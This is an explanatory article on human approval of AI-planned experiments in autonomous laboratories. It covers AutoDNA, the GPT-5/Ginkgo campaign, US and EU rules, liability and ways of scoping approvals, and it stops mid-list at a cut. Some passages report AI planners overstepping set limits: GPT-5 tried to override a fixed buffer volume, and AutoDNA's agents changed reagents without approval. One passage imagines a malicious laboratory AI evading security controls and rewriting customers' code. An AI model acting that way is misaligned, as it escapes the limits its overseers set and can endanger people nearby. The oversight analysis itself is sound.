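# Human review and approval of AI-generated experiments in autonomous laboratories

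## What an autonomous laboratory does and why its runs need approval

In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. Researchers use these laboratories to look for catalysts, solar-cell materials, enzymes and drug candidates, and some of the machines run for weeks with nobody at the bench. Human review and approval is a proposed safety requirement for these laboratories. Before the machines start, a person who understands the experiment checks the planned steps for danger and either approves them or sends them back.

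Most of the equipment is ordinary laboratory equipment that no longer needs an operator. A liquid handler dispenses measured volumes of liquid into tubes or the small wells of a plastic plate. A robotic arm carries tubes and plates between instruments. A plate reader measures the light that each well absorbs or gives off, which shows how much of a substance the well holds. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a company in Boston, the robots are one-armed machines in glass cases with a track running between them, according to WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026). Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, now spends more of her time designing experiments that a robot can carry out overnight.

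### From a goal to the next plan

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the work as a loop. The software selects an experiment based on what it has learned so far and translates it into a protocol. The machines carry out the protocol, the software analyses the data and updates its model, and the loop starts again. One pass through the loop, from plan to measurement, is a run. A campaign is a series of runs towards one goal, in which earlier results determine later runs.

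*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA and RNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. AutoDNA consists of instruments and a set of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models, each with its own job. In one small example, a user typed in the goal, which was a test to detect a DNA sequence in some samples. The goal included a fluorescence reading every five minutes and a threshold of 3,000, above which a sample would count as positive. One agent then wrote the experimental plan, which sets out the materials, their amounts, the order of the steps and the reasons for them. This plan had three steps, which were to mix the reagents, incubate them and measure the fluorescence.

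Another agent then wrote the code that made a pipette move and mix liquids, the robotic arm cap and carry the tubes, and a thermal cycler (a programmable heating block) go to 39 degrees. The plan had not mentioned caps, but the agent inferred that the tubes needed sealing during incubation. The agent had also left out a transfer of reagent, which would have left the heater and the fluorescence meter running on empty wells. It found and fixed this by checking the code against descriptions of the instruments. The machines then ran the test, and the software reported five of the eight samples as positive, which matched a test done by hand.

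So a correct plan can become faulty code, and code can contain sensible steps that are not in the plan. A reviewer who reads only the plan will miss both the faults and the added steps. King points out that every link in the loop can fail separately. The software may compile a valid design wrongly for a particular instrument, or a robot may receive the right command and fail physically.

Unlike a diagnostic test, which stops when it has its answer, a campaign uses each measurement to plan the next step, so the experiment changes as it runs. Wu and colleagues also asked AutoDNA to build DNA strands with an enzyme, first maximizing the yield and then minimizing the time. The first procedure gave a yield of 93.0% per added unit. Over the following rounds, the agents chose a different washing buffer, added a surfactant called Tween-20, and raised the concentrations of cobalt chloride, the enzyme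 and the DNA building blocks, which brought the yield to 98.0%. They then shortened the reaction, the yield fell to 97.8%, and they stopped. Nobody had given them a list of permitted changes. A person who had read only the first plan would not have known about the surfactant or the higher concentration of cobalt chloride, which is toxic.

### Levels of autonomy

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) sets out a five-level scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars.

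| Level | Name | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Helps with set tasks, such as dispensing liquids or analysing data |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Also takes on some intellectual work, such as drafting a protocol |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Completes whole cycles alone and needs people only when something abnormal happens |
| 4 | High autonomy | Writes protocols, runs them, draws conclusions and revises the hypotheses that people gave it |
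| 5 | Full autonomy | Does all the research once people have set a broad goal |

In July 2025, Tobias and Wahab placed most autonomous laboratories at Level 3, the most advanced published ones at Level 4, and none at Level 5. AutoDNA fits the description of Level 4. King uses a different scale, with six levels from 0 to 5, so "Level 3" in a safety document is ambiguous unless the document names the scale.

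Tobias and Wahab also describe a variant that rates software and hardware separately, which a reviewer may find more useful. The software rating indicates how much of the plan no person wrote, and the hardware rating indicates how much of the run no person will see. Neither rating measures danger. A Level 3 system that heats a flammable solvent may well need a closer look than a Level 4 system that moves microlitres of DNA. King lists risk as a separate item to report from autonomy, and *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues that permission should depend on the particular action and its surroundings rather than on an overall autonomy score.

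### AutoDNA and the missing approval

The newest laboratories need little human help during a run, as the largest demonstration of AutoDNA shows. A user asked the system to store a sentence by Stephen Hawking in DNA and later to read it back. The agents designed an encoding, had the machines synthesise 78 short strands, stored them, sequenced them and recovered the sentence. The job took 162.9 hours, nearly a week, and 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments. Wu and colleagues report that people intervened only to refill reagents. Nature published a later version of the work on 4 November 2026. By then, writing and reading back data took 11,382 instrument operations, according to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), which lists the remaining human work as restocking reagents and consumables and maintaining the machines.

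Wu and colleagues describe no step in which a person approves the plans or the code. The planning agent checks its procedures against the stock of reagents and passes them to the coding agent, which checks its own code and sends it to a third agent for scheduling and execution. According to Wu and colleagues, the entire workflow proceeds without human intervention. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, a Chinese news report on the Nature version, likewise describes the system as checking its own programs. Approval was not part of the design, but this does not prove that nobody reviewed the code, since a paper about automation has little reason to record that a student looked it over on the first day.

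*PUDA* (2026) describes control software for autonomous laboratories in which an AI agent can draft a protocol, explain what the hardware will do, and then wait for approval. Commands that move instruments, apply voltage, heat a reactor or use up samples go out only after a person has agreed. The feature borrows from AI coding tools, which already ask their users for permission in this way. An approval step is therefore easy to build, but it takes up the reviewer's time and leaves machines idle during the review.

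### What Tobias and Wahab recommend

Alexander Tobias and Adam Wahab work at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. Their recommendation is that whenever an autonomous experiment runs, people with knowledge of that experiment should be responsible and accountable for its safety. In practice, they write, those people must review and approve "all experimental plans and executable code". A person in this position is called the responsible reviewer in what follows. The review should cover:

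- the safety characteristics of the chemicals and other raw materials;
- the sequences of biological molecules and the identities of biological strains;
- how the machines will handle, mix and dispose of materials throughout the project;
- the measures for detecting and containing spills and similar mishaps, and for shutting down safely.

Developers should also add visual symbols and short plain-language summaries to make the reviewer's work as easy as possible. They should separate the parts of the system strictly enough that nothing can alter the plans or the code after the reviewer has approved them. Otherwise, the machines might run something that no reviewer had read.

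The recommendation is only about a paragraph long, and Tobias and Wahab do not specify what knowledge qualifies a reviewer, how long a review should take, or what happens in the middle of a campaign. Read strictly, "all" plans would include each new procedure that AutoDNA's agents wrote while improving the DNA synthesis, so the laboratory would have had to stop after every round until somebody had read the next procedure. Tobias and Wahab ask bodies such as the Laboratory Safety Institute to publish guides with sample hazard analyses and training materials, which would have to supply much of the missing detail.

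### How well the reasons hold up

The most direct reason is that AI cannot yet be trusted to take charge of safety. Tobias and Wahab assert this without measurements, but *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has since tested it. The study gave more than 30 AI models 164 tasks, along with pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. Some tasks were harmless, and others were so dangerous that the model should have refused them. In the open-ended part of the test, a model had to name the hazards, explain the risk and write a sequence of actions. People scored 87.3 overall and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 53.7. A plan can evidently be good in most respects and still fail, since GPT-5.2's action sequences earned nearly the same average score as the human ones, 86.6 against 88.4, but only 50.0% of them passed, against 85.4% for people.

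Stronger models have appeared since that test, so the gap may be smaller now. The test also measured how well a model recognises danger in a picture, which is a different skill from writing a safe protocol. It supports the claim that a fluent plan is not necessarily safe, but it does not measure how often today's systems write dangerous plans, and Tobias and Wahab give no figure for that either.

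Some planning errors are harmless because no machine could carry them out. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that, during a campaign of more than 36,000 tests at Ginkgo, OpenAI's GPT-5 included so many reagents in its mixtures that it specified a negative volume of water, which the staff noticed. Review matters more for errors a machine can execute. King points out that a false sentence from a language model is merely undesirable, while a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people at risk.

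Tobias and Wahab also argue that an autonomous laboratory may have nobody present to notice a mistake. In a conventional laboratory, the person doing the experiment smells the solvent or sees the wrong bottle on the bench. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for autonomous laboratories, likewise observes that traditional laboratory safety assumes people are present and able to step in at critical moments. That assumption fails in a laboratory like the one where a robot tested 143 ways of growing retinal cells over 111 days. It fails most clearly in a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory whose customers submit experiments over the internet, because the people who understand the experiment may be in another city. Tobias and Wahab imagine faulty AI-written code causing a cloud laboratory to mislabel or misload its materials, which then react to produce something noxious with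 no knowledgeable person close enough to intervene.

This is a sound reason for moving human judgement earlier, though approval cannot replace everything a person in the room would do. A reviewer can see from the plan that two reagents should never be mixed, but not that a tube will work loose on the ninth day, which is why the list of items includes spill detection and shutdown. Tobias and Wahab note that autonomous laboratories usually handle small quantities of chemicals, which limits most fires and toxic releases. Small quantities give less protection in biology, because an organism that escapes can multiply.

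Tobias and Wahab also argue that a single widely reported accident could lead to obstruction of all autonomous laboratories, including the careful ones. They cite no precedent. The nearest case so far involved credibility rather than safety. A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported dozens of new materials in Nature in 2023, and the paper needed correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* treats the episode as a test of the field's limits, but work on autonomous laboratories went on. An explosion or an escaped pathogen might well provoke a harsher response, though nobody can say how much harsher. Concern for reputation is also a weak motive for careful review, because an approval that only looks thorough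 protects reputation almost as well as a thorough reading, at least until something goes wrong. Tobias and Wahab add that human approval keeps legal liability with people, since no legal system holds a machine liable for damage.

Tobias and Wahab also point out, however, that autonomous laboratories could make laboratory work considerably safer overall, because people make mistakes, get tired and lose attention. A liquid handler does not pick up the wrong bottle because it is tired, and a technician who is not in the room cannot breathe the fumes. They want developers to go further and have the AI look up and apply the safety information for every experiment it plans. They give no accident rates for autonomous or conventional laboratories, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Automation also mostly makes the execution of a plan safer, and a machine will carry out a dangerous plan that might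 have made a person at the bench hesitate. Reviewers can get tired too, since they may have to read many documents in a day.

Other papers on autonomous laboratories recommend less strict approval rules. *Discovery Foundation Models* proposes letting low-risk code run automatically within limits on network access and computing, while requiring explicit authorisation for uses of such things as physical instruments, scarce materials and sensitive data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for human authority over goals, scope and ambiguous outcomes to be explicit and logged, which is less strict than requiring a signature on every plan. The rule that people must approve everything is a non-binding recommendation by two authors, in an article that mixes a review of the field with their own opinions. A laboratory's legal duties apply whether or not it follows this recommendation,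 and following it does not fulfil them.

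## Who approves a run and what the law requires

A responsible reviewer would need to understand the chemistry, biology, robots and code to approve everything that Tobias and Wahab want approved, and few people understand all four. Most laboratories would have to divide the review among the scientist who set the goal, the engineer who looks after the machines, the chemical safety officer and, for work with organisms or genetic material, a biosafety committee.

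| Reviewer | Can judge | Usually cannot judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist who set the goal | Whether the materials and amounts suit the question, and which results would look wrong | What each command makes a machine do, or the hazards of a reagent from another field |
| Automation engineer | Whether the code matches the plan, and what happens if a machine stops halfway | Whether two substances react dangerously, or what a DNA sequence does |
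| Chemical safety officer | Toxicity, fire risk, ventilation, storage and waste | Whether the code carries out the precautions in the plan |
| Biosafety committee | The risk from an organism or sequence, and the containment it needs | The code, or every run of a fast campaign |

The scientist is the obvious choice for responsible reviewer, but is also the person who most wants the run to go ahead. The scientist may also know an AI-written plan less well than one they wrote themselves. When AutoDNA's agents raised the concentration of cobalt chloride, a molecular biologist could have judged whether the change would help the enzyme, but its effect on the waste was a question for a chemical safety officer.

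Some dangers are visible only when someone reads the plan and the code together. Suppose a plan ends with an extraction in hexane, a flammable solvent, and the code keeps the plate uncovered at 60 degrees for an hour because an earlier version of the method used water. The safety officer reads the plan and sees a few millilitres of a familiar solvent. The engineer reads the code and sees a valid heating command. Both read their part correctly, but the robot still releases flammable vapour next to a heater. The reviewers therefore need to see each other's material, and one of them has to be responsible for the plan and code in combination.

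One signature is enough for a run that mixes food dyes in water. A second is needed when the run involves a hazard the responsible reviewer does not understand, or when that reviewer proposed the experiment and stands to gain from it. A law or a funder may also require someone else's approval. Extra signatures can make a review worse, though, if each person assumes that another has checked the difficult part. Each signer should therefore state what their signature covers.

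### Customers and operators of cloud laboratories

In a cloud laboratory, the reviewers may work for two different organisations. The customer knows what the experiment is for and what is in the samples, while the operator knows the machines, the ventilation and which other customers' materials are nearby. Neither can do the whole review alone, because the operator may receive a tube labelled only with a code name to protect a trade secret, and the customer may never have seen the laboratory.

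A workable division of responsibility makes the customer answerable for the plan and for the identity and hazards of everything it sends. The operator is answerable for how the code behaves on its machines, for keeping incompatible materials apart and for dealing with spills. Somebody must also be able to stop the run. Tobias and Wahab recommend that a human supervisor be available with the power to pause or end any experiment that shows signs of malicious behaviour. In a cloud laboratory, only the operator can place that supervisor near the machines.

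Tobias and Wahab discuss safety but do not list what operators screen. They quote the paper on Coscientist, an AI system that plans and performs chemistry experiments. The operator Emerald Cloud Lab collaborated on that work. Coscientist's developers tested whether it would devise routes to illicit compounds. They concluded that fully monitored cloud laboratories are safer than machines that are merely connected to the internet, and they mentioned the major operators' screening and monitoring systems. That statement is about deliberate misuse and gives no reason to think that an operator would notice an honest customer's code heating the wrong solvent.

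Tobias and Wahab expect commercial operators to be careful out of self-preservation. This is plausible, but a customer still needs to know which checks the operator makes. The customer should ask for a written list of the materials the operator refuses and the tests it performs, and treat anything not listed as unchecked.

The division is less clear if the operator also supplies the AI. Tobias and Wahab imagine a cloud laboratory where one central AI serves many customers. If that AI turned malicious and got past the security controls, it could rewrite the code for several of their experiments. When they wrote in 2025, no operator offered such a service to the public. A customer of such a service would have to approve code that the operator's AI had written and might still be able to change.

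### The OSHA Laboratory Standard

The main US rule on chemicals in laboratories is the Laboratory Standard (29 CFR 1910.1450) of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), covered employers must write a Chemical Hygiene Plan and review it at least once a year. The plan must state when an operation, procedure or activity requires "prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee before implementation". The last amendment listed in OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* dates from March 2012, so the rule is older than today's AI planners.

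The employer has to decide which operations need approval, and the standard doesn't list any. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, gives the example of work with a potentially explosive chemical. An employer could require approval for every AI-written plan, or only for plans that contain a reagent new to the laboratory. It could also write approval rules that don't mention AI.

The standard covers AI-written plans because it applies to the use of hazardous chemicals regardless of who or what planned it. An AI's plan needs prior approval whenever the same plan from a graduate student would. But a Chemical Hygiene Plan is not required to address software, so an employer can comply without anyone reading the code.

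The employer must also appoint a Chemical Hygiene Officer, defined in the Code of Federal Regulations as an employee qualified by training or experience to give technical guidance on the hygiene plan. The definition includes no power to approve or stop an experiment, so an employer who wants the officer to have that power should put it in writing. The plan is also narrower than a full safety review, because it is only required to protect employees from health hazards. The standard defines explosive and flammable properties separately, as physical hazards, so a plan that meets the minimum may deal poorly with a runaway reaction.

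The standard excludes laboratory work with no potential for employee exposure, but most existing autonomous laboratories would have a weak case for claiming this exclusion. The standard's examples of such work are dip-and-read test strips and commercial kits such as pregnancy tests. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* (Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, 2026) describes a possible future laboratory in which robots do all the work and people supervise from outside, but in most current laboratories somebody still has to refill the reagents, empty the waste and repair leaking valves.

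According to OSHA's *Hospitals eTool*, OSHA's laboratory standard does not cover making a chemical for commercial sale, even in small quantities, or testing a product for quality control. Other OSHA standards apply to that work. A cloud laboratory that makes compounds for paying customers should therefore check which rules apply before relying on the prior-approval clause.

### The NIH Guidelines and their proposed replacement

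The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal funder of biomedical research, publishes the main guidelines for genetic work in the United States, which cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA. Compliance is a condition of NIH funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the guidelines apply to all such research at an organisation that receives NIH support for it, including projects that NIH does not fund. A private cloud laboratory without NIH support does not have to follow them, though NIH encourages voluntary compliance.

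The current NIH guidelines, issued in April 2024, require each institution to have an Institutional Biosafety Committee of at least five people. At least two must have no other connection with the institution, and no member may review a project in which they take part or have a direct financial interest. NIH also recommends including a member of the laboratory's technical staff, who may be the only committee member to have watched the robot work. Some experiments are exempt. Others, depending on the risk, may need approval from both NIH and the committee, approval from the committee alone, or only a notice to the committee when the work starts.

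Putting new genes into disease-causing bacteria, for example, usually needs the committee's approval before it begins. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, must sign a registration document that gives:

- the sources of the DNA and the nature of the inserted sequences;
- the host organism and the vector, which carries the DNA into it;
- any foreign protein that the host is meant to produce;
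- the containment conditions.

The committee independently assesses containment and examines the facilities, procedures and staff training. The guidelines therefore apply to an AI-written plan if its materials fall within their scope. They do not require the investigator to submit code or disclose that an AI designed the experiment, so a committee could approve the work without knowing about either.

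An institution is also responsible for research it sponsors elsewhere. A university that sends a gene-insertion experiment to a cloud laboratory would probably still need its own committee's approval, regardless of what checks the laboratory's operator does.

Two changes in 2025 made it easier for outsiders to examine these committees and their past reviews. Institutions must now publish the approved minutes of meetings held since June 2025, as the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) reports. NIH also publishes committee members' names and roles, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*.

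NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines. It would cover biohazards in general, including unmodified pathogens and toxins, but not genetically modified plants. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after final publication, so it cannot apply before spring 2027.

The draft would affect multi-round campaigns most. An approval would last at most three years, and any change that might affect the original safety assessment would need prior approval. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk research for the whole committee, which the present guidelines do not allow (NIH, 2026). The same would apply to minor amendments of approved projects, so if an AI proposed a minor strain change between rounds, one person could approve it without waiting for the next committee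 meeting. Running research without the required approval would become a violation that the institution must report to NIH immediately.

The NIH draft mentions AI only in its definition of a novel organism, which includes organisms created with synthetic biology and AI together. If the standard US biosafety manual gave no risk group or containment level for such an organism, both NIH and the committee would have to approve the work. The draft does not mention code review. It does require investigators and committees to consider how people handle the material, for instance whether a step creates an aerosol, so a committee has good grounds to ask how the robot handles open tubes.

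Dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, falls under a separate federal policy. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, institutions and principal investigators will have to attest that their proposed research does not meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and a third-party board will provide federal oversight. An investigator who signs at the start of an AI-run campaign may be attesting to experiments that the AI has not designed yet.

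### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

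The human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to supervising a run than to approving it beforehand. The article does not require anyone to review AI-written code, and it will seldom apply to experiment planners, because Article 2 exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if they were developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Experimental plans are output, so a planner built only for research falls outside the Act along with its plans.

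A laboratory that uses a general commercial model cannot rely on that exemption, because the developer did not make the model solely for research. Even without the exemption, Article 14 would apply only if the planning system were high-risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists high-risk uses including employment, education, law enforcement and credit, which are very different from choosing the next reaction.

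AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows that category. According to its recitals, AI intended solely for automation or performance optimisation has no safety function. That would include software used only to raise a yield, but not software that detects gas leaks.

The omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

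### The Machinery Regulation

The robots come under the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation covers software and autonomous systems, including AI with a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

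The main duties fall on the manufacturer and apply before a machine goes on sale or into service. They cover the robotic arm, its guards and its safety software, but not the plan the arm carries out on a particular day, and they do not require anyone to review the experiment's code. A laboratory that combines several machines into one system for its own use can become the manufacturer of that system. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but an installation meant to run for years would be hard to describe as temporary.

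The law is less clear on files that limit how an AI may use a machine. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard allows a vendor to specify, for example, the speeds and angles an AI may use with a heavy robotic arm. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that whoever writes such a file may have written a regulated safety component, and that for high-risk categories the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity would not be enough. It is plausible that the file is a safety component if people rely on it to keep the arm slow near them. It is doubtful that a fixed speed limit would need more than the manufacturer's declaration, because the stricter treatment of AI concerns safety functions that learn.

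An older EU law, the Chemical Agents Directive (98/24/EC), comes closer to requiring approval before a run. Under it, an employer may begin a new activity with hazardous chemicals only after assessing the risk and putting the necessary precautions in place. The directive does not mention code, but it applies to AI-written plans as to any others.

### Liability and the nominal approver

These laws put most duties on employers, institutions and manufacturers. Tobias and Wahab want identifiable people to be responsible as well, since the machine cannot be liable. Someone injured in an autonomous run needs a person or an organisation to claim against, and the claim becomes harder if everyone involved can blame "AI or machine failure". A reviewer who approved the plan had the information and the chance to stop the run, and a court can examine how they used them. Tobias and Wahab also consider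 liability a powerful deterrent, which should make reviewers more careful.

The premise about machines is sound, but an injured person can often seek compensation without a named approver. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence. Injured employees in the United States can usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault, and the maker of a defective machine may be liable under product liability law. An organisation is also more likely than a junior researcher to have the money to pay. A named approver mainly adds evidence, because a dated approval, in whatever form the rules on electronic signatures allow, shows who knew about the solvent and when. Tobias and Wahab cite no measurements of whether the threat of liability makes reviewers catch more errors.

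An approver may also take the blame for an error that nobody could have caught. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. AutoDNA's largest demonstration took 9,365 hardware steps, which would take 26 hours to read at ten seconds each. A reviewer facing a deadline would probably sign without reading most of them. If step 6,000 then caused a fire, the signature would draw attention to the reviewer and away from whoever set the deadline or decided against a temperature sensor.

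Negligence law offers the reviewer some protection, since liability generally depends on what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. But if the reviewer is not liable because the error was impossible to catch, the injured person knows who approved the run and still has no claim against them. The liability argument is therefore weakest for the same errors that make the reviewer's position unfair. A disciplinary panel or journalists may also be less careful than a court about what the reviewer could have known.

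The objection is a good reason to reject nominal approval, but not to remove the approver. The organisation should accept responsibility for errors that a competent review would miss, and the reviewer should answer for the checks they agreed to make. That is fair only if the reviewer has enough time and knowledge to make those checks and can refuse a run without being punished. The laboratory should record what each reviewer received and how long they had to read it. Careful reviewers can then defend their work, and others can see whether the laboratory allowed too little time, such as ten minutes for 9,365 steps.

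## Deciding what one approval covers

One approval can cover more than one run, so a laboratory doesn't have to choose between reading 9,365 steps and signing without reading them. The reviewer can approve each run separately, each batch of runs, or a range of possible runs. A batch is a group of runs that the AI designs before it sees the results of any of them. An approved range is a set of materials, amounts, conditions and operations within which the AI may choose runs without asking again.

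| What one approval covers | What the reviewer reads | Where it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | The full plan and code for that run | Work in which one mistake could seriously injure someone, at a pace of a few runs a week | Machines stand idle, and a reviewer who sees many similar runs may stop reading closely |
| One batch | The materials, the conditions and the most extreme runs | Moderate hazards, with hours or days between rounds | The reviewer can miss one dangerous run among hundreds of ordinary ones |
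| A range | The limits, and the worst run they permit | Low hazards, and campaigns too fast for people to follow | The reviewer answers for runs that nobody has designed yet |

Tobias and Wahab want people to approve "all" plans, which clearly allows the first two choices but allows the third only if the range itself counts as the plan. A reviewer should therefore approve a range only if they would approve each run in it on its own, including the worst one.

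### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks campaign

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a campaign in which people could have reviewed each plate but not each mixture. The goal was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four wells each. After six rounds in six months, the protein cost $422 a gram, 40% less than the best earlier result.

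Published figures for the size of the campaign differ because they count different things. Over the six rounds, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 unique mixtures. These are the right figures for estimating the work of review because they cover what GPT-5 designed, although the mixtures listed round by round add up to 28,008, a discrepancy of about 5%. Smith and colleagues also give a total of over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for everything they ran, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses these larger figures. Neither account explains the extra 100 plates, though some may be retests of the best mixtures. The 36,000 are mixtures rather than single reactions, since at four wells each they would make 144,000 reactions, which fits the reported total of almost 150,000 data points.

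In practice the team used a range. Reshma Shetty of Ginkgo told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people set the objective and the "experimental guardrails" at the start and left the detailed designs to GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the machines, so GPT-5 decided only what went into the wells. Each design then had to pass a schema check, an automatic test that a plan has the required form and that its values lie within set limits. The main limits were:

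- a total volume of 20 microlitres in each well;
- a fixed 2 microlitres of buffer which, with the cell extract and the DNA, left 11 microlitres for GPT-5 to fill;
- only reagents on the laboratory's list, in permitted volumes;
- a fixed plate layout, with set numbers of repeats and controls.

Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as it needed.

OpenAI says this validation was meant to ensure that the robots could physically carry out each experiment. It was not a hazard review, and a schema check can pass a dangerous plan that has the right form. The range was safe mainly because the wells were tiny and the reagents were mostly salts, sugars, buffers and the building blocks of proteins and RNA. The same kind of check would give much less protection if the reagents were strong oxidants and flammable solvents.

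The reagent list was therefore the most important safety limit in the campaign, and people kept control of it. GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents in its notebook entries that the team asked it to rank them. It proposed more than 20, including glucose, the enzyme catalase and a lithium salt of acetyl phosphate. It also proposed various other enzymes, most of which the staff could not buy. The staff obtained the reagents that were commercially available and added them to the list for the third or fourth round.

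Suppliers sell many dangerous chemicals, so a reagent's availability does not show that it is safe. In a more hazardous campaign, the responsible reviewer should approve each new material before anyone orders it, and should compare it with everything already on the list. Changes that people make also need review. To make dispensing more reliable, Ginkgo's staff altered several stock solutions and raised the pH of one, a solution of the amino acid tyrosine, to 12, which is caustic enough to injure an eye. That change would still fall within an approved range that named tyrosine but not the strength and pH of its solution.

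Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the fixed buffer volume to make room for other reagents, which pushed the total above 20 microlitres. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. This rate is low, but it includes only the flaws that people noticed after the plates had run, and those flaws concerned the science rather than safety. The reagents were so mild that the campaign could hardly have shown how often GPT-5 designs something dangerous.

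The first flawed plate is probably the one with the negative volume of water. According to Scientific American, the staff ran it anyway, at a slightly larger volume than specified. The few extra microlitres of buffer and sugar did no harm, but the people at the machines had widened a limit on their own authority. A laboratory that works with more dangerous materials should decide in advance who may do that.

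### How long the reading would take

If a reviewer had spent 15 minutes on each of GPT-5's 480 plates, the work would have taken 120 hours, or three 40-hour weeks spread over the six-month campaign. Spending 2 minutes on each of the 29,527 mixtures would have taken about 984 hours, or nearly 25 weeks, which is almost all of one person's working time during the campaign.

The 120 hours are manageable, but 15 minutes for 78 mixtures is less than 12 seconds each, which is too short to read every mixture. The reviewer would instead have to look for new reagents, the largest volume of each reagent, and any well that differs sharply from the rest. Software can sort a plate to show these first.

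The delay from approving each plate separately may matter more than the reviewer's hours. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse one round and propose the next. The last round had 128 plates, which at 15 minutes each would have taken a reviewer 32 hours, or four working days. A single review of the whole round, concentrating on what had changed since the previous one, might have taken a morning. That wait would have slowed the campaign little, since the plates usually incubated for 20 hours anyway.

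### Approval by batch in a chemistry campaign

Batch review works best when the experiments have a regular structure. In OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked with Molecule.one's automated laboratory on a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen in drug molecules. The system generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones, chose four to test and reviewed the experimental plans. Molecule.one's chief executive told R&D World that people gave the experiments final approval.

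One of the four proposals led to 10,080 reactions in two batches. The first batch combined 53 sets of conditions with 96 pairs of starting materials, for a total of 5,088 reactions (Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*). Those pairs used only 20 different starting materials. A reviewer who spent 2 minutes on each set of conditions and each material could read them all in about two and a half hours. Reading all 5,088 reactions at the same speed would take 170 hours and add little, because the same few choices recur throughout.

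During the review, the chemists removed a common solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), because they worried it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. OpenAI calls this the largest correction people made. This is one case, and nobody ran the original plan to see what would have happened, but a review should catch this kind of error. A chemist who checked the solvents and the oxidants on separate days might have approved both.

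### Writing a range as constraints

The words "small amounts of the usual solvents at moderate temperatures" do not define a range, because two people could disagree about whether a run falls inside it. *Safe-SDL* offers a more exact method, which it takes from self-driving cars. An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an autonomous system is designed to work. For a car it might be dry motorways in daylight. For a laboratory, *Safe-SDL* writes it as

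C = {x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every i}

Here x is a list of numbers describing the laboratory's state, such as temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the materials in each vessel. Each rule c_i turns this list into a single number, and the state obeys the rule if that number is zero or negative. C is the set of states that obey every rule. The rules can express equipment limits, chemical compatibility, areas that a robotic arm must not enter, and the order of steps.

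A reviewer could write the range for an oxidant screen like Molecule.one's with four limits. The numbers are illustrative, though close to the ones the chemists used:

- c₁(x) = T − 60, where T is the temperature of the liquid in degrees Celsius;
- c₂(x) = V − 30, where V is the volume in the well in microlitres;
- c₃(x) = n − 0.5, where n is the amount of strong oxidant relative to the starting material;
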